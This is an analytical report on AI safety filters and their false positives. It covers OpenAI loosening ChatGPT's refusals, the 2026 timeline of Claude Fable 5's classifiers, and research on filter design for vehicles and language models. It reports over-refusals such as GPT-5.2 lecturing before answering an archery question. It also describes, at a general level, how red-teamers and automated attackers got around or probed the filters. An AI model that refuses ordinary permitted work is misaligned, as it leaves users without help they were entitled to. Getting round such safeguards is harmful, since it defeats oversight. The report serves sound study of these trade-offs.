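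OpenAI's stated plan was to loosen a filter it had deliberately made strict, but needless refusals were only part of the explanation. Altman's claim about new tools concerns how well the filter can tell cases apart, while his slogan, "treat adult users like adults", is an argument about freedom. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, he also appealed to freedom when he defended the erotica decision against criticism. A filter that refuses an adult's request for erotica because the rules forbid it is working as intended, so changing the rule does not correct a false positive.

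Competition is another plausible motive. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, points out that rivals, including Elon Musk's xAI, had already introduced more sexually explicit features. This is the reporter's observation, and Altman did not give it as a reason. There was also political pressure against loosening, since Axios reported that a US senator was circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors.

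The March 2026 release is linked much more directly to false positives. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, said the company had "heard feedback" that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, refused questions it could have answered safely and sounded overcautious or preachy. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 first said it could not help anyone hit a real target, then offered general physics and help with fiction. GPT-5.3 asked for the arrow's weight and the bow's strength, and calculated a maximum range.

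The archery refusal is a good example of a nuisance intervention. GPT-5.2's warning that better aim makes a bow more dangerous was accurate, but archery is an ordinary sport and the physics is in textbooks. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.2 eventually answered the question, so part of the complaint was about the lecture that came first.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, reports that the new model produced more disallowed sexual content than either of its two predecessors in OpenAI's tests. It also did worse than GPT-5.2 on self-harm, both in single answers and in long simulated conversations. It matched or improved on earlier models in most other categories, and on average it was safer than GPT-5.1 but less safe than GPT-5.2.

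OpenAI does not say that reducing refusals caused these results. The model differed from its predecessor in other ways, so the tests cannot show the cause, but a looser threshold would produce this combination. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that ChatGPT had separate safeguards against sexual content and that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm. VentureBeat reported that the new model did not support adult content, so it did not include the relaxation Altman had planned for December.

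### What Anthropic's models did

Anthropic tests its Claude models for harmful answers and for refusals of harmless requests, and reports both. The results have not moved steadily in one direction.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response to 98.8 percent of requests that broke its rules, up from 97.3 percent for Opus 4. Later that year, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 percent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, which looks like a stricter threshold. A month later, it said that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, which looks like a better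 ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic kept a stricter filter on Claude Fable 5, a more capable model than Opus 5, and said in September that the version after it had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

Users have complained about refusals of harmless requests. Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026) describes Claude refusing to help with a story in which aliens produce documents that cast doubt on religious history, even after the writer explained that it was fiction. When he repeated the prompts in a new conversation, Claude wrote the scenario without objecting. He guessed that Anthropic had made its models stricter to satisfy the US government after a dispute over Fable 5.

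The writer had already thought of moving to Google's Gemini because it was better value, and the refusals made him appreciate Gemini's consistency. Users who cannot adjust an assistant's filter can still leave, so a developer can lose customers over false positives without receiving any complaints. This also makes it hard to tell whether a developer loosened a filter because of competition or because of false positives.

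### Filters that customers control

Many people use these models through other companies' products, and those companies can choose how strict the filter is, partly by choosing the model. Al Hasan and Biswas note that a permissive model needs stronger moderation from whoever deploys it, so a company that picks DeepSeek-R1-7B over Qwen-2.5-7B and adds no moderation of its own ends up with a much looser filter.

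The developer's own product can also have protections that a customer's product lacks. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the model receives extra safety instructions, than through the API without them. OpenAI likewise includes its extra safeguards against sexual content in ChatGPT.

Customers can often change a separate content filter as well. In 2025 Google let developers using its Gemini models choose how readily its filters blocked categories such as harassment and dangerous content. It turned these filters off by default for its newer models, so developers who never changed the settings relied on the model's own training. Microsoft's Azure service turned its filters on by default and let customers adjust them, but required approval to switch them off completely.

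A company might choose a looser filter setting after too many false positives, because it makes software for crime novelists or police, or because it has its own filter. Counting these settings would show how common they are, but someone would also have to ask the companies whether false positives were the reason.

### Do the benchmarks overstate the problem?

Over-refusal benchmarks use prompts that sound dangerous, unlike most requests. Llama-3-8B refused 11 percent of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 2.8 percent of those in BOLD, a set of ordinary openings from Wikipedia articles. Llama-3.3-70B refused about one in 10,000 of the BOLD prompts. Results also differ between over-refusal benchmarks. Airavata refused 41 percent of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and 1.6 percent of those in XSTest. At Opus 4.5's refusal rate of 0.23 percent, someone who asked ten harmless but sensitive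 questions a day would be refused about once every six weeks.

Complaints can exaggerate the problem too. When the Android Authority writer went looking for refusals, he met resistance in one of about half a dozen conversations, and he says many people use Claude every day without trouble.

But refusals can fall mostly on a few people, which an average doesn't show. A novelist, a virologist or a security researcher may ask sensitive questions all day, and a refusal disrupts a long piece of work more than a casual chat. These users are also the most likely to complain, so a developer who responds to complaints may be relaxing the filter for everyone because of a problem concentrated in a few professions.

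Tests for harmful answers also overstate how common those answers are. OpenAI built its tests from conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. GPT-5.3's worse results on self-harm therefore show that the model is weaker on difficult cases, but they do not measure how many people received a harmful answer.

There is even less evidence of harm to actual users. Altman's announcement came amid reports of people whose mental health had worsened during long conversations with chatbots, but the relaxation cannot have caused those cases because they came before it. For GPT-5.3, OpenAI's trials with real users found no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, but a trial can easily miss a small increase in such rare answers. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring after the launch to find out why its two kinds of test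 disagreed.

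## What happened to the filters on Claude Fable 5 in 2026?

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that it had deliberately set to block many harmless requests. Over the next five months it tightened the filter once and loosened it at least three times. It usually said how much less often the filter would interrupt people, but it published much less about how many dangerous requests got through.

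Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of security organisations and infrastructure providers. The filter is the main difference between them, so a request it misses reaches a model Anthropic thought too risky for general release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with nearly all biology questions blocked |
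| 10 June | Anthropic drops a hidden restriction on AI-development requests |
| 12 June | A US government order leads Anthropic to suspend the model |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity filter |
| 6 August | Anthropic loosens the biology filter |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 launches with a looser cybersecurity filter |
| By November | Fable 5.2 blocks fewer requests again |

### The launch

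The filter's monitor is a set of classifiers that, according to Anthropic's launch post, flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When they flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, partly because the new model could predict how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 and acknowledged that the filters were "stricter than would be ideal".

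A capable fallback makes a strict filter easier to justify. Under the likelihood-ratio rule, the evidence a filter needs before intervening is proportional to the harm done by a false positive. If getting an answer from Opus 4.8 is a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, the filter should intervene on a tenth as much evidence.

But a switch can affect more than one answer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some sessions stopped mid-task. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on the weaker model after a switch until the user switches back, and the filter may fire again because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a user can be blocked over text that someone else wrote.

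By 11 June, seconds0, a self-published test, had put 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of them (36 percent), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The filter blocked every high-school biology question and 73 percent of the virology questions, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, which suggests that it was reacting to the subject more than to any sign of danger. The test was small, and its author warns that Anthropic can retune the filter at any time.

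With blocks this concentrated, a biology teacher might be blocked in nearly every session even if the average is one in 20. cozypet's *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a personal blog post, makes a related point about agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one session. Suppose that an ordinary chat has five checks and a 5 percent chance of a block, and that every check carries the same independent risk. An agent that goes through 300 checks has about a 95 percent chance of being blocked at least once. Real checks are not independent, and an agent sorting invoices may never touch a restricted subject, but the example shows that a rate per session is a poor guide for someone who runs long tasks.

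### The restriction that users could not see

Anthropic had also planned to reduce the quality of Fable 5's answers, without telling the user, when a request seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. The plan was on page 13 of the model's safety report, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the reaction to it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling". Other critics said that the plan would keep academics from testing the model properly and that people could no longer trust Anthropic's releases.

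Late on 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic gave in and agreed to send these requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user. According to an 11 June changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, an earlier version of the card had described the initial safeguards.

This changed what users could see but did not obviously weaken the filter, since flagged requests still lost access to Fable 5. It still mattered for false positives, because a researcher who gets a worse answer without being told cannot tell a false positive from an ordinary model mistake, and so cannot report it or take the question elsewhere. But a visible block also shows a rival which requests the filter catches, which is presumably why Anthropic wanted to hide the block.

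The Understanding AI article also describes an ordinary false positive from that day. Its author asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the filter sent the question to the weaker model. By the time the article came out, Fable 5 was answering the question normally.

### The safety margin

Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) why it blocked requests that it knew were probably harmless. Its classifiers cannot reliably separate these requests from harmful ones, so it lets through only requests that look very clearly safe. The likely harmless requests it blocks make up what it calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

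In July Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by attacking it | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, or fixing a known flaw | Allow, though the margin may catch some |

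Widening a filter's safety margin means lowering the danger score at which it blocks a request. If openly harmful requests score at least 7 out of 10, a threshold of 7 would catch them all, but an attacker can disguise a request so that it scores only 5. A threshold of 5 would catch the disguised request too, but it would also block every harmless request that scores 5 or 6, such as a programmer's question about a faulty login page. A car's emergency brake doesn't have this problem, because no one disguises obstacles as plastic bags.

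Anthropic chose not to wait for a filter that could better tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It later estimated that waiting for a much better filter would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months.

Anthropic counts false positives more narrowly than blocked users would, including only requests that the classifier was not meant to block. If the filter stops an honest security tester from attacking a client's network with permission, the block is intended, so it does not count even though there was no hazard. Anthropic's false positives could therefore fall sharply while such testers remain as frustrated as before.

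### The suspension and the stricter filter

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had obtained help that the filter should have blocked.

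Anthropic disputed how serious this was, saying that the researchers had reached only into the safety margin and that weaker models, including some from competitors, could provide the same help. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own filter, though it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

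Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reported that the company admitted the classifier flagged more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more. The 99 percent figure covers one known technique that the classifier had been trained to recognise, so it gives little idea of how well the classifier would block a new one.

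Government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. In an earlier, brief test, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a method that would unlock a range of blocked behaviour. A public bug-hunting programme had found no such method in over 1,000 hours.

One reported miss kept Anthropic's most capable public model off the market for almost three weeks, while the false positives had so far led to complaints. A developer in that position has a strong reason to accept more false positives, and Anthropic did so in July.

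Some security executives doubted that any filter would be enough. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*, Andrew Rubin, head of the security company Illumio, argued that attackers would go "straight after the capability itself". Jamie Moles of ExtraHop, another security company, questioned the need to release such a model to the public. Both objections concern whether to release the model, so a stricter threshold would not address them. Neither man offered evidence about how often the filter failed.

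### Loosening the biology filter

On 6 August Anthropic updated the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), dated the next day, reported that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85 percent across Anthropic's products in testing. Fable 5 would now usually answer questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model, which left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic planned to serve researchers through separate programmes for vetted users.

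The remaining blocks are hard to eliminate. Scientists grow dangerous pathogens to make live vaccines, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A classifier that sees only the request may be unable to tell such a project from preparation for an attack, however well Anthropic trains it.

The 85 percent figure counts fallbacks and does not show whether more dangerous requests got through. If the June filter blocked 1,000 biology requests in a week, ten of them dangerous, and the August filter blocked 150, those 150 could include all ten or none. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate for either version.

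How Anthropic made the change suggests that the classifier did get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data. If it had only wanted fewer complaints, it could have raised the threshold without doing any of this. A filter that blocks "What is protein?" can also let through many more requests before it lets through a dangerous one.

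But Anthropic also drew the change as a boundary moving towards the harmful end, with a narrower safety margin, as a higher threshold would produce. A narrower margin leaves less room to catch disguised requests, unless the classifier also got better at recognising them. Anthropic most likely removed many useless blocks and accepted some additional risk, whose size nobody outside the company can estimate. Since the launch, Anthropic had also replaced Opus 4.8, the fallback it chose in June for blocked biology requests, with the newer Opus 5.

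Constantin called the update a careful bet and reported that the earlier over-blocking had become a running joke. One observer joked that Fable 5 still refused to say how babies are made.

### Loosening the cybersecurity filter

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1. According to MacRumors (2026), users of its coding tool, Claude Code, should see around 60 percent fewer cybersecurity false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the 60 percent as a drop in interventions per session for some users, which would also include correct blocks. Axios also reports 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, but this is probably the August reduction again, since Anthropic says it released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

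By then, false positives were making Claude less attractive to some customers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic could still say that it had planned to loosen the filters from the start, because it had promised on launch day to reduce false positives.

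The evidence about misses is much better for cybersecurity than for biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that its classifiers "fully saturate" a test made of harmful cybersecurity requests, meaning they scored about as high as the test can measure. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which could make up to 400 calls to the model and rewind whenever the filter blocked it. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. Its filter also blocked significantly fewer ordinary defensive tasks, such as writing secure code, than Fable 5's did.

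A filter that catches about as many attacks while blocking less harmless work appears to be better at telling the two apart. However, a test on which the filter gets the highest possible score cannot reveal a small decline, and Anthropic had an AI model decide which sessions were purely defensive. Outside tests provide some support. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get a working attack and never got one from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they got one by combining its answers with help from a less capable model.

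Anthropic also narrowed the filter's scope so that Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code for anyone, though the filter still blocks such searches in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. But anyone can read the source code of open-source software, so attackers can use this exemption too. Whether the change weakens the filter depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more from it, which Anthropic's tests of the filter do not measure.

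The model itself also changed, apart from the classifiers. Anthropic tested both versions without the classifiers on harmful and harmless requests across 16 subjects, with these results:

| Version and setting | Harmful requests answered harmfully | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, no added instructions | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5.1, no added instructions | 5.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5, on Claude's website | 0.46% | 0.59% |
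| Fable 5.1, on Claude's website | 0.47% | 0.34% |

On the website, refusals of harmless requests fell by about two-fifths, with no real change in harmful answers. Without the website's safety instructions, harmful answers rose by almost three-quarters, and there were already almost no needless refusals. Anthropic says its grading was deliberately strict and many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use but included practical detail. Even so, the new model looks like an improvement on the website but a step backwards for companies that build on it without adding their own safeguards.

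### Since October

In October, Anthropic's help page still warned users of Fable 5 and 5.1 to expect high fallback rates on routine security tasks. Anthropic also bills for some requests that the filter blocks before the model has answered, including those about biology. It says this disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge makes probing the filter more expensive, but honest biologists also pay it when the filter blocks their questions. Anthropic limits these charges to the categories where its false positive rates are lowest, which do not include cybersecurity.

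At the end of October Anthropic published figures for a separate monitor, described in Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. After each answer, the model assesses whether the conversation may involve harm and, if so, flags it for later review without blocking anything. On Fable 5 the monitor found 78 percent of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The comparison does not show which conversations both systems missed, or how many requests got past the blocking filter before or after August. The monitor's false positives take up reviewers' time but do not interrupt users' work.

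By November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2. Le Goff reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that Anthropic's early tests found about 55 percent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. He also mentions an independent evaluation in which the filter still blocked a request for a plan to make an application more secure and sent it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it wants to allow defensive requests like this one.

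Anthropic uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to narrow the filter. Users rarely report harmful answers, but Anthropic also invites security researchers to report ways around the cybersecurity filter. It could also run one fixed set of harmful biology requests, including disguised ones, through the June and August classifiers and publish both miss rates. It could keep the requests themselves secret.

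## What reduces false positives without letting more hazards through?

Anthropic reported a large drop in the number of harmless biology questions that Fable 5 blocked, but did not report how many dangerous ones got through. Raising the threshold for blocking reduces false positives but also lets more hazards through. A better remedy either separates harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately or makes each false positive less disruptive. Several filters from 2026 do one or the other, though the guarantee each one offers covers less than its name suggests.

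### Getting more information before intervening

A filter needs a signal of where trouble is likely if it is to be strict only there. In the race-car simulation by Borquez and Fisac, the signal came from a neural network trained to compress and rebuild the laser scans on which the driving software had trained. The network rebuilds familiar scans well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error is a rough sign that the driving software is less trustworthy. The filter was looser when the error was small.

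The filter can switch settings without losing its safety guarantee, because every available setting keeps the car safe as long as the filter's assumptions about the car and the track hold. On the dry track, where the assumptions held, the car was as fast as with a fixed loose setting. On the slippery track the guarantee no longer applied, but the car still finished every lap, half a second faster on average than with the strict setting. Without a filter, it crashed on every slippery lap.

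Where the guarantee doesn't apply, the benefit depends on two conditions, which Borquez and Fisac state as a hypothesis. The driving software must be more likely to act dangerously where trust is low, and trust must be low where the filter's model is wrong. The second condition held partly by luck, because the software had trained only on gentle left-hand bends. If it had also trained on sharp corners, the filter would presumably have stayed loose there, and the car might have crashed. The researchers measured lap times and crashes but did not count interventions, so the faster laps are indirect evidence that fewer interventions were needless.

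Another way to get information is to ask for it. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, built a controller for AI models whose accuracy may slip as conditions change, such as a model that reads medical images from one hospital after another. Many monitoring systems raise an alarm when the incoming data look different, but the model may be coping perfectly well. Before taking a disruptive step, this controller pays for some correct answers:

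1. It watches signals that need no correct answers, such as a rise in the model's uncertainty.
2. It picks recent cases at random, requests the correct answers (labels) for them, and computes the model's error rate on that sample.
3. It adds an allowance for the sample being small, which gives an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. If the bound is within a limit, here 20 percent, it makes at most a cheap correction. Otherwise it hands cases to people and schedules a return to an older version or a retraining.

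In the researchers' cost units, a label costs 0.05, a handover 0.3 and a retraining 12. These are the results on the hospital images:

| Response to changing data | Total cost | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm only | 3.2 | 46 |
| Adapt the model continuously | 58.0 | 3 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 |
| Controller without the label check | 18.7 | 7 |
| Controller with the label check | 24.6 | 0 |

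The label check removed the remaining violations and raised the cost by about a third, but the total was still less than half that of continuous adaptation. Results were similar on two other data streams, with one violation in one and none in the other. The cost combines labels and interventions, so it does not show how many interventions were needless.

With 95 percent probability, the bound never falls below the true error rate, so a model that has become too inaccurate will trigger the fallback. But a model that is accurate enough can trigger it too. If a model's true error rate is 10 percent and there are 50 labels, a standard statistical allowance is about 17 points, so the bound comes to 27 percent and the controller hands cases over unnecessarily. With 200 labels, the allowance is under 9 points and the model passes. The controller's own allowance has to be larger, because it must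 hold at every moment, not just once.

The guarantee also requires the controller to choose cases at random, because a sample of only suspicious cases would not represent the model's overall performance. The method can measure common errors but will usually miss rare ones. If one case in 100,000 is a hazard, 200 random labels have about a 0.2 percent chance of including one. The labels also arrive after a delay, 50 steps in the experiments, which is too late for a car that must brake within two seconds.

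A second check does not always make a filter better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. In Claude Code's auto mode, the longer second check cut the number of harmless actions blocked to a twentieth, but it missed more than twice as many dangerous ones.

### Limits on needless interventions

Some filters have a mathematical limit on how often they intervene needlessly. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) designed one for vehicles in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*. At each moment, the filter calculates where the proposed command would put the vehicle, then draws hundreds of random plans for what the vehicle could do next. If at least one plan avoids a collision, the filter allows the command and stores that plan as a backup. Otherwise, it overrides the command and follows the backup from the previous moment.

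A filter like this can intervene needlessly if a safe plan exists but none of its draws finds it. More draws make that less likely. Let ε be the largest share of safe plans that the designer is willing to overlook, and β the chance that the guarantee fails. The number of draws, N, must satisfy:

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1)

With ε at 10 percent and β at one in 10 quadrillion, the filter draws N = 757 plans. If it then overrides a command, it is practically certain that at most 10 percent of the plans it could have drawn were safe.

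Because the limit is defined in terms of plans the filter could have drawn, it depends on how the filter generates them. Park and colleagues compared a generator that spread its plans over several routes around the obstacles with one that clustered them around a single route. Both met the 10 percent limit easily, but across a grid of starting positions the clustered version intervened at 5,730 and the spread-out version at 4,672, or 18 percent fewer. Drawing ten times as many plans cut interventions by less than 3 percent for either generator. In one run the clustered version left the robot stuck. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee isn't an absolute measure of how restrictive a filter is.

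The filter, with its 757 draws, was also tested on simulated cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, in 100 cases for each number of cars.

| Cars | Collisions without the filter | Collisions with the filter | Cases with an intervention | Of those, needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 21 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 38 | 23 |

The last column shows unnecessary interventions, found by subtracting the cases that would have ended in a collision without the filter from all the cases in which it intervened. No case ended in a collision with the filter running, so it must have intervened in every case that would otherwise have done so. The remaining cases would have ended safely without it. In each of those, a safe continuation existed when the filter first intervened, but the draws had missed it. With five cars, the filter intervened in 27 percent of the cases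 that needed no help, while staying within its 10 percent limit throughout.

Still, a filter that searches more widely for a way out is better at telling harmless commands from hazardous ones. It allows more harmless commands without accepting any collisions. The safety guarantee depends on the filter having an exact model of the vehicle and looking further ahead than the time the vehicle needs to stop. On a road with unknown grip, the model would be wrong in the way that made Sahin and colleagues' simulated cars leave the track.

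A language model can have a similar limit. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that works while the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, a small classifier estimates the chance that the finished answer will be safe. If a token would bring that chance below a threshold, the filter discards it and draws another, so the user gets an altered answer instead of a refusal.

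The limit follows from counting. Suppose the model would answer 1,000 prompts, 900 safely and 100 unsafely, with the same odds on every prompt, and the threshold is 30 percent. If the classifier's estimates are exactly right, then of the answers that drop below 30 percent, fewer than 30 in 100 would have ended safely. So for every seven unsafe answers that the filter interrupts, it interrupts at most three safe ones. There are only 100 unsafe answers, so it can interrupt at most about 43 safe ones, or 4.8 percent of the 900. In general, for a threshold c and a chance p that the model answers a prompt safely:

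share of safe answers interrupted ≤ c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

At a threshold of 50 percent the limit in the example rises to 11 percent, and at 80 percent to 44 percent.

A real classifier's estimates are never exactly right, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using answers that a judge has already rated safe. They choose a threshold at which the filter would act on no more than a target share of those answers. In their tests, the share it acted on stayed close to the target.

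This method limits needless interventions but not misses, so a developer could meet a target of 1 percent needless interventions and still let most unsafe answers through. In the maze experiment, by contrast, the researchers held misses fixed and compared refusals. The limit is also an average over prompts like those in the test set. A virologist's questions may differ from them, and the filter could then interrupt her far more often. An answer counts as safe only if the judge, here another language model, rated it safe.

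In one of their experiments, the filter raised the share of harmless answers on three sets of prompts from 84 to 93.5 percent, from 76 to 93.5 percent and from 86 to 92.5 percent, with targets for needless interventions of 45, 85 and 65 percent. A filter that refused that many harmless requests would be useless, but this one changes the model's choice of words, which a user may not notice. At equal levels of safety, the answers also stayed closer to the model's original ones than with three competing methods. The target only sets the balance between safety and needless interventions, so most of the improvement comes from discarding tokens selectively and keeping each needless intervention small.

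### Making each intervention cheaper

Operators have less reason to switch a filter off if each false positive is less of a burden. In the rare-hazard example, the operator who bore 4 percent of the harm rejected filter A because it prevented 792 in harm to that operator, while its false positives imposed a burden of 1,000. If each false positive were a quarter less burdensome, the total burden would be 750 and the operator would keep the filter. The threshold would not change, so the filter would miss the same hazards as before.

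Braking gently while the filter checks whether an object is real lets the check start closer to the object. A car at 20 m/s on a wet road that allows 0.4 g needs 51 metres to stop. Suppose the filter needs one more second for the check. If it does nothing during that second, as Uber's software did, the car covers 20 metres, so the check must begin 71 metres from the object. If it brakes at 0.2 g during that second, the check can begin at about 60 metres. If the object turns out to be a bag, the car has slowed from 45 to 40 mph, which the driver behind can easily match.

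The filter gets a second look for half the distance, which may help it tell hazards from false alarms. But beginning at 60 metres instead of 51 also means reacting to more distant objects, which causes more small slowdowns. This is worthwhile only if drivers mind several small slowdowns less than one hard stop. Tesla's drivers also complained about unexpected slowing.

Graded warnings apply the same idea to people's attention. In the specialist hospital where pharmacists sorted prescription alerts into three levels, doctors still heeded over half of the middle-level alerts while ignoring nearly all of the lowest-level ones. So frequent minor alerts need not make people ignore important ones, provided the two look different. The risk then comes from sorting errors, because a dangerous prescription placed in the lowest level is almost as likely to go through as if there had been no alert.

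Removing alerts needs the same scrutiny. Doctors at the medical centre that redesigned its system to give 75 percent fewer alerts had been getting 48 per admission, of which about four mattered. A 75 percent cut leaves 12. If those 12 include the four that mattered, one alert in three now matters instead of one in twelve, and discrimination has improved greatly. If the redesign had dropped alerts at random, only one of the four would remain on average.

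Override rates can't show whether a redesign removed only unnecessary alerts or important ones too. If an admission called for four alerts and the system gave only two of them, careful doctors would override none, but half the important warnings would be lost. To find out whether patients were harmed, a hospital would have to count injuries. Suppose one admission in 1,000 ends in an injury that an alert might have prevented, and the redesign raises that rate by a fifth. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 430,000 admissions in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. It is therefore much easier to show that overrides fell than to show that harm stayed the same.

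Sending blocked requests to a weaker AI model instead of refusing them also makes false positives less disruptive. This works when the weaker model is nearly as good at the harmless request and much worse at the dangerous one. Anthropic says that Opus 5, which answers the biology questions that Fable 5's filter blocks, is not as capable in biology. A biology teacher loses little from the switch, but a drug researcher loses a good deal because the skill they need is also the dangerous one. Anthropic also has to keep checking the gap between the two models, because a better fallback annoys users less but can give more help to an attacker whose request the filter correctly caught.

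### Different thresholds for different users

Some false positives occur because the filter has no information about who is asking. A request for help attacking a company's network could come from a criminal or from a security tester the company has hired. A classifier can't distinguish them from the words alone, but a verification programme can by checking who the user is beforehand. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for example, gives life scientists access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work.

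Verification changes the base rate, and the likelihood-ratio rule determines how much the threshold should change in response. Suppose a million sensitive biology requests include ten harmful ones, and verified scientists send 800,000 of the million, including one of the harmful ones.

| | Requests | Harmful | Base rate | Evidence needed to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | Baseline |
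| Verified scientists | 800,000 | 1 | 1 in 800,000 | 8 times as much |
| Everyone else | 200,000 | 9 | About 1 in 22,000 | Between a fifth and a quarter as much |

The filter now discriminates better because it uses a fact that separates harmless requests from harmful ones. The scientists get far fewer blocks without a rise in expected harm. But the last row shows that once most honest experts have moved to their own programme, the remaining requests are more suspicious on average, so the public filter should become stricter. The people still using it include students, amateurs, retired scientists and researchers at institutions too small or obscure to vouch for them.

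To join a programme that verifies users, applicants must spend time proving who they are and give a company details about their work. Some people will give up, and others will never hear of the programme. A check that takes a week also won't help a researcher who needs one answer today. Applying is probably easiest for staff at large universities and drug companies, which have people to handle the paperwork.

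Another objection to verification is that it would keep out many amateurs and lone attackers but do much less against the best-resourced attackers, who would get a looser filter once verified. Anthropic justified its strict biology filter partly by citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. These states employ real scientists and can presumably supply real credentials. In the table, if verified accounts sent three harmful requests instead of one, the justified relaxation would fall from eight times to under three.

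A few determined impostors may get verified, which is a reason to keep some filter in place for verified users and to review how they use the model. Blocking everyone would be justified only if the harm from those impostors outweighed the benefit of all the research that the filter would stop.

### Rules for weakening a filter

Sometimes weakening a filter is right, as it was when Tesla disabled its faulty emergency braking for about a day. The difference from Guam is that Tesla restored the protection. An organisation can make restoration the default by having every bypass expire. If each suppression at Guam had lapsed after 30 days, the FAA would have had to renew it about 30 times before the crash, with a written reason each time.

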